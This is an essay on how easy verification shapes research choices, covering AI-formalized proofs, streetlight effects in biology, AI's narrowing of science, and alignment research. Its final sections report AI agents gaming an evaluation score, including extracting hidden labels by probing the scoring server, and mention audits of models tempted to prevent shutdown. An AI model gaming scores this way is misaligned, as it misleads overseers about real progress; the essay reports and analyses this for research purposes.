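Two fields account for under a third of the important problems but nearly all of the problems with a bounty. The two lists define their categories slightly differently, and one small site isn't representative of mathematics, but the skew is large and has an obvious cause. A question about whole numbers needs only definitions that Lean has had for years, while a question in modern geometry may require someone to write hundreds of new ones first.

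### Formalization widens the area that Lean can check

Writing those definitions and translating existing proofs into Lean is called formalization. Until recently it was very slow. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, gives the earlier example of the Kepler conjecture, which states that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. Thomas Hales and a large team took more than a decade to prove it formally, finishing in 2014.

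Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, after he and Richard Taylor repaired an error in his first version. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean version. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by keeping a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents can split a statement into parts or look up which unproved parts are ready for work. Each proof is in its own file, so dozens of agents can work without interfering with one another.

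Two months later Anthropic repeated the exercise with a newer model, 1,000 agents, an ordinary database in place of the special platform and no researcher directing the work. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), the run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens (the chunks of text a model writes) as the first, and the proof was a seventh as long. The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, along with the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof. They therefore did not have to choose the milestones or get the definitions right, which is a good part of the intellectual work in a formalization.

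The classification of finite simple groups has a far longer proof. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them all, and van Doorn had stated it in 2019. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In a thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant thought it hopeless to ask humans to formalize anything so long and proposed the classification as a standard challenge for AI. The company Axiom Math met the challenge in October 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and obtained 43.1 million lines of Lean.

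The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published proofs, besides many misprints and missing assumptions. The most serious concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a fault in the published argument and proved the theorem a different way, as they explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true despite the fault. That seems to be the usual outcome. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on gwern.net, observes that flawed proofs of true claims appear to be much more common than false claims. Mathematicians evidently have ways of telling what is true that don't depend on every line being right, and this limits how much a formal proof of an accepted theorem can add.

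A formalized textbook matters more to the question of drift than a formalized theorem. In November 2026 Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains that a single proof in this field may rely on a long chain of earlier theorems before its main argument begins. Until those theorems and definitions were in Lean, nobody could use it to check a new result soon after its discovery, and some results could not even be stated in it. Researchers and AI agents can now import them. Permanent tags link each Lean definition to the matching passage in the human text, which makes it easier to see whether the two mean the same thing.

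What Lean can check depends partly on the labour of formalization, which AI has greatly reduced. If the range of what Lean can check keeps growing at this pace, the skew in the bounty catalogue should shrink, though formalization can't supply a statement that nobody has thought of.

### What a checked proof leaves out

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a £1 million grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem over five years. He compiled Anthropic's first proof on a 96-core machine, which took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's whole mathematics library, and the proof passed a check with a tool called comparator. On his blog Xena, in *FLT* (2026), he congratulated the company but wrote that, mathematically, the work "tells us essentially nothing". He had already been 99.9% sure of the theorem, and the formal version follows the early literature. He expects the same methods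 to make refereeing less painful and to expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but not written down anywhere. He thinks Anthropic won't do one part of his own project, a document that lets people explore the modern proof.

The classic account of why that part matters is *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) by William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry. He held that mathematics aims to advance human understanding, and that theorems are one means to it. He thought the controversy over the 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colours suffice for any map had little to do with doubts about the result, and arose because people wanted a proof they could understand.

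Thurston's main evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years, mathematicians were advising students to avoid the subject because he was solving all its problems, and most people left the field. He said plenty of good questions remained. He blamed his write-ups, which assumed background that few readers shared, and his belief that people only wanted answers. They also wanted to understand the subject themselves, and they needed "theorem-credits", his term for the published results that earn jobs and promotion. When he moved to three-dimensional geometry, he spent much more time on lecture notes and explanation and left more of the theorems to others, and that field grew.

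OpenAI's release could do to many fields what Thurston did to one. It contains hundreds of answers but gives the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes the credit problem from the perspective of someone who claimed a result. David Bessis, a mathematician who left for a start-up, announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger colleague would develop it, but later realized that claiming the result had removed any incentive to write it up. His second-best theorem takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminary definitions are right, so nearly all of the achievement lies in the definitions, which a count of theorems leaves out.

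This is the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, with theorems as the measured task and explanation as the unmeasured one. Mathematicians created the incentive to favor theorems long before AI, but AI has made theorems easier to produce. That could push mathematicians toward explanation, as the theory of scarce verification would suggest, or it could remove the work that paid their salaries.

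There are early signs that mathematicians can learn from the machine's proofs. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments from mathematicians in the days after the release. One of them, Roman Sauer, has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a certain layered object from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in the solutions to two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart". He recognized it easily, and learned that it applies more widely than he knew. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that if human mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 solutions, they could use them for new things. This is one of his reasons for keeping human understanding at the centre.

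Aaronson has less patience with the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained in a statement condemning the release that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". He compares this to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had ordered all those identities. The complaint is also weak because mathematicians had posed the problems, often decades earlier, and the model worked through their list. Whatever its other faults, the release did not pull the field toward questions that mathematicians would not have asked themselves.

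### Questions from working mathematicians

Mathematicians mostly settle smaller questions that come up in the course of other work, so famous conjectures and bounty lists are a poor sample of what they do. Eleven mathematicians, among them Martin Hairer, Daniel Spielman and Lauren Williams, designed *First Proof* (February 2026) to test AI on these smaller questions. They published ten that had arisen in their own research, in subjects from topology to numerical linear algebra. They had already solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never posted the answers online, so no model could have seen them in training. They released the answers in encrypted form and published the key about a week later.

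Answers had to be proofs but didn't have to be written in Lean, so experts had to read them to check them. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six of the ten questions, according to most of the experts consulted, though they disagreed about one of the six. It offered no solution to the other four. OpenAI published attempts at all ten. It first thought six were probably right, but withdrew that assessment for one after outside comments. With only ten questions, six successes are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere between about 30% and 85%. The systems also predate the solutions of the summer and autumn, so the scores are a lower bound on what AI can do now.

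The graders disagreed because the test does not use an exact checker, but doing without one lets it cover questions chosen because somebody needed the answer. The models did respectably on these questions without any program to score their attempts, which is some evidence against the view that AI mathematics works only on problems whose answers are easy to check exactly.

The designers acknowledged that their test covers only what they regard as the last and best-specified stage of research, after somebody has found the question and the framework in which to ask it. Testing the earlier stages would require judges to decide whether a new question or definition was worth having, which has sometimes taken mathematicians decades.

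## Whether data and AI narrow the questions scientists ask

Finding out whether a gene causes a disease may take years of experiments, and no proof checker can shorten that time. In the meantime, biologists rely on data that others have collected, which can partly substitute for a checker. A published result shows that a line of research has some value, and a large dataset lets programmers score a prediction model by hiding some of the measurements and comparing them with the model's guesses. If easy checking also draws effort in the natural sciences, researchers should be crowding into areas where data already exist.

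### How a good lead can hurt a group

The joke about the drunk under the lamp-post doesn't explain why scientists would make the same mistake. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *New Things Under the Sun*, points out that a sober person who had dropped the keys in a field would ignore the lamp. Accurate information can't make a single rational searcher worse off. But scientists learn from one another's attempts, and *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how accurate information can then leave a whole group worse off.

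Their model is simple enough to work through by hand with the paper's example values. Five researchers can choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. The researchers choose in turn and can see one another's choices. The results then become public, and everybody chooses again. Several people can pick the same project and each earns its full value, much as several laboratories can build on one finding.

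If nobody knows anything at the start, every project is worth 3.6 on average. The five researchers lose nothing by spreading out, so they cover all five projects. There is a 67% chance that at least one project is worth 15, and everyone moves to the best project for the second turn. Each researcher earns an average total of 14.6 over the two turns.

Now suppose an earlier study has shown that one project is worth 6. A researcher who takes it twice earns 12 for certain. A researcher who tries an unknown project gives up 2.4 on average in the first turn (6 minus 3.6), but has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 15 and earning 9 more in the second turn, or 1.8 on average. Trying an unknown project therefore loses 0.6 on average, so all five researchers take the known one. Each earns 12 instead of 14.6, and the group has no chance of finding a project worth 15.

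Yet the gamble would have benefited the group, bringing each of the five researchers 1.8 on average, or 9 in total, while the explorer alone bore the 2.4. Economists call it free-riding when everyone waits for somebody else to make discoveries that all can use. The information is not harmful by itself. If four of the researchers agreed to explore while one took the known project, they would average 15.4 each, more than they would without the information.

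The trap arises only when breakthroughs are neither too common nor too rare. If they were more common, researchers would explore out of self-interest, and if they were much rarer, the known project would be the best choice for the group too. Learning that a project is worthless does no such harm, because everyone avoids it and spreads out over the rest. The trap also depends on the short horizon. With a third turn, a lone explorer would earn 19.2 on average against 18 for playing safe, although letting a colleague explore first would be better still. The model therefore fits a postdoc with a two-year contract better than a laboratory with secure funding.

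### Rubies and diamonds

Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested the model on people. In an online experiment run from Vienna in December 2024, students in groups of five searched five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. They knew that 60% of the gems were topazes, 20% rubies and 20% diamonds, and that in a typical round these were worth 1, 6 and 11. Each round had two turns, as in the model. In some rounds, the players saw from the start which gem one mountain held. The main experiment covered 480 rounds.

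| What the players saw at the start | Group earnings, as a share of the maximum | Hidden mountains explored | Rounds in which somebody found a diamond, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| A topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| A ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| A diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

Groups that knew where a ruby was earned more than other groups in the first turn, but fell behind by more than that in the second. They earned only slightly less overall, but they missed the diamond in more than half of the rounds that had one. How much this matters depends on how much better a breakthrough is than a decent result. A diamond in the game was worth less than two rubies, but a cure may be worth far more to patients than a partly effective drug.

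The players also explored more than the model predicts. With these payoffs, self-interested players who don't mind risk should never have left the ruby, yet groups explored 45% of the hidden mountains. The players who disliked risk most were the least likely to explore.

Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain earned its payoff, seeing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, and the drop in diamonds found shrank from 56 percentage points to about 24. When only the first player earned it, everyone had to spread out and the effect vanished. Scientific credit lies in between. According to research that Hoelzemann and colleagues cite, a follow-up project gets about 79% as many citations as a similar project that reached the finding first, so scientists lose little by joining a crowd.

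### Genes and diseases

Humans have over 19,000 protein-coding genes, and approved drugs target fewer than 10% of them. To see whether early leads hold back the search for the genes behind diseases, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores gene-disease pairs by the strength of the evidence linking them. They called the top 10% of pairs breakthroughs, the next 30% medium and the rest low. For each of 5,519 diseases, they noted the highest-scoring gene linked to it before 2000 and followed the research until 2019.

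Two rare diseases illustrate how early data can narrow research. Tangier disease leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on it. They didn't find the real cause, a different gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, turned up only weak links, so researchers looked more widely and found the cause in 1991. The two diseases had a similar number of publications.

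In the main comparison, diseases with a medium gene by 2000 were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough by 2019 than diseases with only low genes. Breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer, and each later paper on these diseases introduced 0.14 fewer new genes, where the average was 0.73. The abstract reports 16 points, which matches the result for a narrower sample of diseases with more than 25 publications. The paper's many alternative calculations show how much the results depend on such choices. An asterisk marks results that chance could easily explain.

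| Version of the comparison | Change in chance of a breakthrough | Extra wait | Change in new genes per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | −10.5 points | 1.7 years | −0.14 |
| Diseases with more than 25 publications | −16.2 points | 2.8 years | −0.11 |
| Diseases with more than 5 publications | −4.3 points* | 0.9 years | −0.21 |
| Early period ends in 1995 | −2.4 points* | 0.6 years* | −0.15 |
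| Only the top 5% count as breakthroughs | −2.3 points* | 0.6 years* | −0.11 |
| Only diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019 | does not apply | 0.7 years* | −0.07* |

The last column shows the most consistent result, which is that researchers try fewer new genes after a medium discovery. A year-by-year analysis also found that new genes per paper fell by about 24% of the average once a disease had its first medium gene, with no sign of a decline beforehand. The evidence that this narrower search led to fewer breakthroughs is weaker, because the effect nearly disappears when the cut-offs change.

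Hoelzemann and colleagues found that medium genes rarely turned out to be breakthroughs for related diseases. If they often had, researchers could have had a good reason to stay with them. A gene that was medium for one disease was only 2.5 points more likely to be a breakthrough for a related disease than a gene with no known link to one. For a gene that was already a breakthrough for one disease, the difference was 23 points.

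Such a comparison can't prove causation, since diseases with a medium gene may differ in other ways. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore looked for a chance factor that leads researchers to find a medium gene early for some diseases. Many human genes have a counterpart in laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study, and they appear in the literature 2.6 years earlier than other genes. If many of a disease's genes with mouse counterparts happen to be medium ones, researchers are more likely to find a medium gene first. For Tangier disease, 7 of 27 such genes were medium, compared with 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

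The share of medium genes predicted early medium discoveries very well. With this share as the instrument, a medium discovery is estimated to lower the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delay it by 16 years. Those numbers are too large to take at face value. The comparison group includes the 58% of diseases in the sample that already had a breakthrough by 2000, so diseases with a medium discovery were bound to look worse. The method also assumes that the share of medium genes affects breakthroughs only through what researchers found early, but a disease with many medium genes may have fewer excellent ones. And the DisGeNET score counts publications and evidence from rodents, so it partly reflects how much attention a gene received. The drop in new genes after each discovery is better evidence than the instrumental-variable estimates.

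The results on competition are also less certain here than in the laboratory. A medium gene lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 percentage points among the diseases with the fewest researchers. The estimate was 4.4 points among those with the most, but it is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or larger than 16.5. The estimated delays were almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

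### Forty-one million papers

None of this involves AI, but AI could make the crowding worse because most AI methods need a lot of data. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, looked for such an effect in 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The study excludes computer science and mathematics because many papers in those fields develop AI methods instead of using them.

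Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT on titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI, with papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels, on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier, after about 7.3 years instead of 8.7.

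To measure the breadth of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model, SPECTER 2.0, which turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar lists, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field and measured the distance from the centre of the points to the farthest paper. They did this 1,000 times and repeated it for papers without AI. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, and AI papers also clustered more closely around a few topics.

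Hao and colleagues also measured engagement, or how often papers that cite the same earlier paper cite each other. Ten such papers form 45 pairs, so if one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cited AI work. The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds" that gather around a popular topic without engaging with each other's work.

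Scientists' use of AI on a topic was related to how much data was available, but had almost nothing to do with the topic's earlier impact or funding priority. This finding bears most directly on drift. As with AlphaEvolve, scientists use AI where its output can be scored.

The study's evidence is weaker on whether AI has narrowed science as a whole, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. They compared AI papers with an equal number of other papers. AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without narrowing science as a whole, unless scientists wrote them in place of broader work. Hao and colleagues write in the abstract that adopting AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", which is more than this comparison can support, especially when AI papers are under 1% of the total.

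The measure depends on the single farthest paper out of 1,000, so outliers have a large influence on it, though the bunching also suggests narrowing. AI papers share words such as "neural network" and "prediction", which may pull them together in SPECTER's space even when their subjects have little in common. The papers that follow up a given AI paper spread over slightly more ground (3.46%) than those that follow up other papers, which is evidence against narrowing.

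The career advantages have a different problem, which is that the study counts scientists as AI adopters if they have ever published an AI paper, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, an author of 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as an adopter, and an author of three papers a 2% chance. Adopters would then be more productive on average even if AI did nothing. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. Still, a reward smaller than 4.84 times the citations would attract people. A young scientist who sees colleagues with AI papers getting ahead has a personal reason to pick a topic with plenty of data, whether or not AI caused their success.

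### AI systems that propose the questions

In nearly all of those papers, people chose the question and AI helped answer it, but newer systems help choose the question. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) describes several. One, SciMuse, uses a language model to suggest research ideas. When 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated 4,400 of its suggestions for interest, they gave nearly a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5. Google's AI co-scientist has language models criticize one another's hypotheses and rank them. When a group at Imperial College London asked it how certain genes move between bacteria, its top-ranked answer matched the mechanism the group had found but not yet published.

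In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accuse this kind of research of the McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who relied on statistics to track progress in the Vietnam War. People who commit the fallacy measure what is easy to measure and disregard what they can't count, then assume it is unimportant, and finally deny that it exists. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI encourages this because every method needs a number to optimize and many need large, tidy datasets. Researchers with a powerful tool then look for problems that suit it, instead of asking what their field needs and building a tool for that.

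Their running example is the search for a solid material that could replace the liquid inside a battery. Such a material must let lithium ions pass through easily, and its conductivity is a convenient number for a program to maximize. But the material must also remain stable where it touches the electrodes, and factories have to be able to make it in bulk. The program MatterGen can generate candidate materials for whatever property a user specifies, but it can't identify which property is holding the field back. Checking the candidates is also slow. A standard quantum calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, and making the material can take months.

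Bisht and colleagues don't extend the argument to mathematics, where a proof assistant can check a proof in seconds. In the natural sciences, their evidence for narrowing is the study by Hao and colleagues, so the charge that AI is already distorting the choice of problems has the same weaknesses as that study. The battery example doesn't depend on that study. A person can choose conductivity without AI, but a tool that finds better conductors in days makes that choice much more tempting.

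They also asked 12 leading models from four providers to propose hypotheses in two scientific fields, and found that the answers converged. This could be worse than the trap that Hoelzemann and colleagues described. Where no data exist, researchers spread out because nothing favours one project over another. But if they all ask similar models, they may all get the same suggestion.

Bisht and colleagues recommend training AI systems with scientific simulations as checkers, but a simulation is also a proxy and will again favour whatever it can compute. Their argument about failed experiments is more promising. Journals rarely publish failures, so models trained on the literature learn little about them. In a 2016 experiment, a model trained on chemists' unpublished failed reactions picked better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. Hoelzemann and colleagues' model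 gives a second reason to publish failures, since news of a bad project doesn't lead other researchers to crowd into it.

Khosrowi's worries go beyond measurement. Philosophers call an idea pursuitworthy if it deserves more work, whether or not it later proves true. Khosrowi raises four questions about letting machines make that judgment:

1. Can these systems usefully guide research, and how could anyone tell?
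2. What standards and values do their recommendations follow, and are they the right ones?
3. Can they lead to truly new discoveries?
4. How can they take account of social, moral and political values, and which views of the aims of science do they fit?

Evaluation is the hardest of these, because recommendations can change what they predict. Suppose a system forecasts that two unconnected concepts will soon appear together in highly cited papers. Researchers who read the forecast might write papers that combine the concepts and cite one another, making the forecast come true even if the topic is dull. Checking a forecast against later papers is easy and nearly exact, but it doesn't show whether scientists should have pursued the topic.

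The training data make this worse. Published papers are the research that got past funders, journals and scientists' own career worries, so a system that predicts them well will tend to recommend what scientists would have done anyway. Khosrowi notes that it may be more useful to hear about a promising idea that nobody is likely to try. A different fix, from SciMuse's developers, is to train models to predict how interesting experts would find an idea, for use when real experts cost too much. Such a model is close to a reward model, with the group leaders as its raters.

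Developers can also design a system to suggest discoveries that scientists are likely to miss. Sourati and Evans (2023) built one for materials science and medicine that uses data on who has worked on what, and with whom, to infer which discoveries scientists are well placed to make and recommend others. They report that these "alien" hypotheses did better than published discoveries. The bias toward familiar questions is therefore a design choice. Khosrowi also concedes that nobody knows yet whether scientists will adopt such systems widely, so for now the harm is mostly potential.

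### Streetlights and floodlights

A prediction can also make a risky project worth trying, by raising its odds of success or making some of the experiments unnecessary. Clancy's review, written around the start of 2025, collects studies that follow the same kind of research before and after prediction tools arrived. That makes them a better test than comparisons of AI papers with other papers.

The first case supports the critics. In 2003 structural biologists got Phaser, a program that helps work out a protein's three-dimensional shape, but only if a close relative's shape is already known. Kim (2023) found that protein families with a member of known shape then gained 7% more solved structures than families without one. Many of the extra structures seem to have mattered little, since a larger share of them never appeared in a journal and no patent cited them.

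Maps linking genes to diseases had mixed effects. Tranchero (2023) studied 1,259 surveys that compare the genes of people with and without a disease. About 85% of the links did not show up again in later studies. Each false link led companies to file roughly 0.1 extra patent applications a year, while each true link led to 0.5 to 0.7, and those patents were more valuable. False links were so much more common that the two kinds led to roughly equal numbers of extra applications in total. Kao (2023) found that clinical trials begun after a cancer map came out were somewhat more likely to succeed than others.

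Clancy's explanation is that tools differ in how much of a field they cover. Phaser was useful only for proteins similar to known ones, but when a tool makes predictions across a whole field, people who follow them may spread out. Clancy's main example was a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, which reported that an AI tool at a large materials company had led to more discoveries, and more novel ones. The paper is no longer credible. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had thanked, say that they have "no confidence" in its data.

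AlphaFold is a sounder example. This DeepMind system learned from protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and it can predict structures that nobody has measured. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins without a known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Laboratories kept measuring structures at almost the same rate, apparently using the predictions to help. AlphaFold's developers worked on a problem with a good dataset and a clear score, as the critics would expect, but other scientists used the result to study neglected proteins.

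Phaser and AlphaFold also give some support to the idea that narrowing is a phase. Phaser pulled work toward familiar proteins, and AlphaFold later pushed work in the same field toward unfamiliar ones. Early adopters begin where the data are, and what they build may reduce the need for data elsewhere. But Hao and colleagues saw the same pattern in the latest papers as in earlier periods, although their evidence on language models is still thin. If narrowing were a passing phase of AI in general, it should have faded at least a little over four decades.

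The benefits may also stay uneven for longer in some fields than in others. *AI in Science* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, contrasts biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where the anomalies that might lead to new theories are scarce. It also finds that tools for design help more than tools for generating questions. AlphaFold needed protein structures measured over decades, and few fields have comparable data.

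Even in biology, where research has widened, Hill and Stein found no evidence so far that companies in the early stages of developing drugs had turned to the proteins whose structures AlphaFold revealed.

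## Measurable problems in AI alignment research

A drug company that targets the wrong protein eventually finds out, because patients don't get better. Alignment researchers often have no such test, because a realistic test for the most dangerous failures could cause the disaster. So they study what they can measure now, such as how often current models lie in staged scenarios. If easy checking distorts the choice of problems in any field, it should do so in this one, and some alignment researchers think it does.

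### Wentworth's accusation

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accused most people working on AI safety of searching under the streetlight, meaning that they chose easy problems over "plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". He linked to earlier arguments for this claim rather than trying to prove it in the post, which is about how the field came to work this way.

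His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when it could hide the truth. Bob works on debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying. They can see that he is making progress on something, but can't easily tell whether it matters to anyone's survival.

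A field could shift strongly toward tractable problems through attrition alone. Suppose newcomers split evenly between hard and tractable problems, and each year 30% of the first group and 80% of the second have enough to show to continue. After three years, only 5% of those remaining work on hard problems, even though nobody changed topic to please a funder. The percentages are invented, but any steady difference between the two rates has the same kind of effect.

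Wentworth adds two other causes. The first is that an AI company's chief executive who wants to race ahead will adopt the ideas of whichever safety thinker seems most compatible with racing. The second is that researchers flinch away from hard problems. For example, a newcomer notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it, which would remove the feedback that most methods need. She sees no way to begin, so she returns to an easier question and justifies the choice afterwards. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, instead of relying on university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He would also keep the recruits mostly separate from the existing field.

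Wentworth concedes that the selection effect would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. His accusation therefore depends on his assumption that work on the easy problems doesn't lead to solutions for the hard ones.

### Is tractable work a mistake?

Several replies challenged that claim. The researcher Leo Gao compared alignment with the history of language models. Sceptics had long dismissed these models as shallow pattern-matchers that made no progress on real understanding. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and the paper that showed how models improve with scale went almost unnoticed, yet scaling turned out to matter a great deal. Work can evidently contribute to solving a hard problem without appearing to address it directly.

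Wentworth answered that some work plainly doesn't, and suggested asking whether the research would still be relevant once someone had solved the rest of the problem. He thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might pass this test. He said it could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. His disagreement with the empirical researchers is therefore narrower than his post suggests, and is partly about how much time they have.

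Other commenters defended feedback, arguing that purely theoretical work gives few signs of whether it is heading anywhere useful, so a researcher can spend years on elegant mathematics that never connects to a real AI system. One also doubted the verdict on Alice and Bob, arguing that theoretical objections to debate show it could fail in the worst case but don't rule out a workable combination of imperfect methods. If such a combination exists, Wentworth may have misidentified the bottleneck. A critical review of the post a year later argued that much of the supposed streetlighting was correct prioritization by tractability. Another reviewer praised the description of flinching but thought that researchers with good taste could also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the big problem.

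The best evidence for tractable work comes from AI companies. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic describes the company's automated auditing. One AI agent puts the model being tested in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another model scores the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic's models improved greatly on this measure between May and November 2025. Simple additions to the training data reduced one kind of misbehaviour to almost zero. The team also found and removed a dataset that was teaching a model to recognize tests, and the final model was less aware of tests and better behaved. These changes would have been much harder to see without a score.

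But Leike also reports that Anthropic worked for a good part of 2025 on supervising hard tasks that lack clear criteria and made little progress. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the tasks it had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning. Progress was uneven even though the company worked on both kinds of problem that year.

### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

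Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion adjustable numbers and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The score, called performance gap recovered, is

(A − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak teacher's performance, C is what the student achieves when trained on correct labels, and A is what it achieves with the method under test. If the teacher gets 60% right, the correctly trained student 80% and the student under test 65%, the score is 0.25. A method that adds nothing to the teacher scores 0, and one that makes up for all the teacher's mistakes scores 1.

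Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start, such as reweighting the training data. They proposed methods, ran experiments, shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. Two of the human researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods. The agents worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, and cost about $18,000.

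| What Wen and colleagues tried | Score |
|---|---|
| Chat: two people tuning published methods | 0.23 |
| Chat: agents without separate starting points | just under 0.7 |
| Chat: agents with separate starting points | 0.97 |
| Best agent method moved to mathematics | 0.94 |
| Best agent method moved to code | 0.47 |
| Second agent method moved to mathematics | 0.75 |
| Second agent method moved to code | worse than no method |

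The human comparison is weaker than it looks. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so their score of 0.97 is partly the result of selecting methods that happened to do well on that test. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the agents did not develop the methods on those tasks. The best method scored well on both, and even its lower score, on code, was about twice that of the best human-tuned method.

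The trial at production scale was less successful. It tested a method that estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example and corrects the labels accordingly. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, the method gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 on chat, and they report no production-scale trial of the method that scored 0.97. They suspect that they failed to extract a good enough signal from the larger model, having tried only one way, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models at hand.

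### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. Testing is a sensible way to check code, but it doesn't teach anyone to supervise a system whose work nobody can test.

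In the cleverest trick, an agent used the scoring server to find correct labels. It submitted its predictions twice with one answer changed, and the submission that scored higher had the correct label for that question. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game but had predicted none of these tricks. They caught and disqualified the entries.

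The same group tried harder to prevent cheating in its follow-up that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and making up facts. Each agent wrote a training method and submitted the trained model without ever seeing the test questions. Another model read the code before it ran. For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents optimized three to five public tests while the researchers kept another hidden. The score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one public test did not improve.

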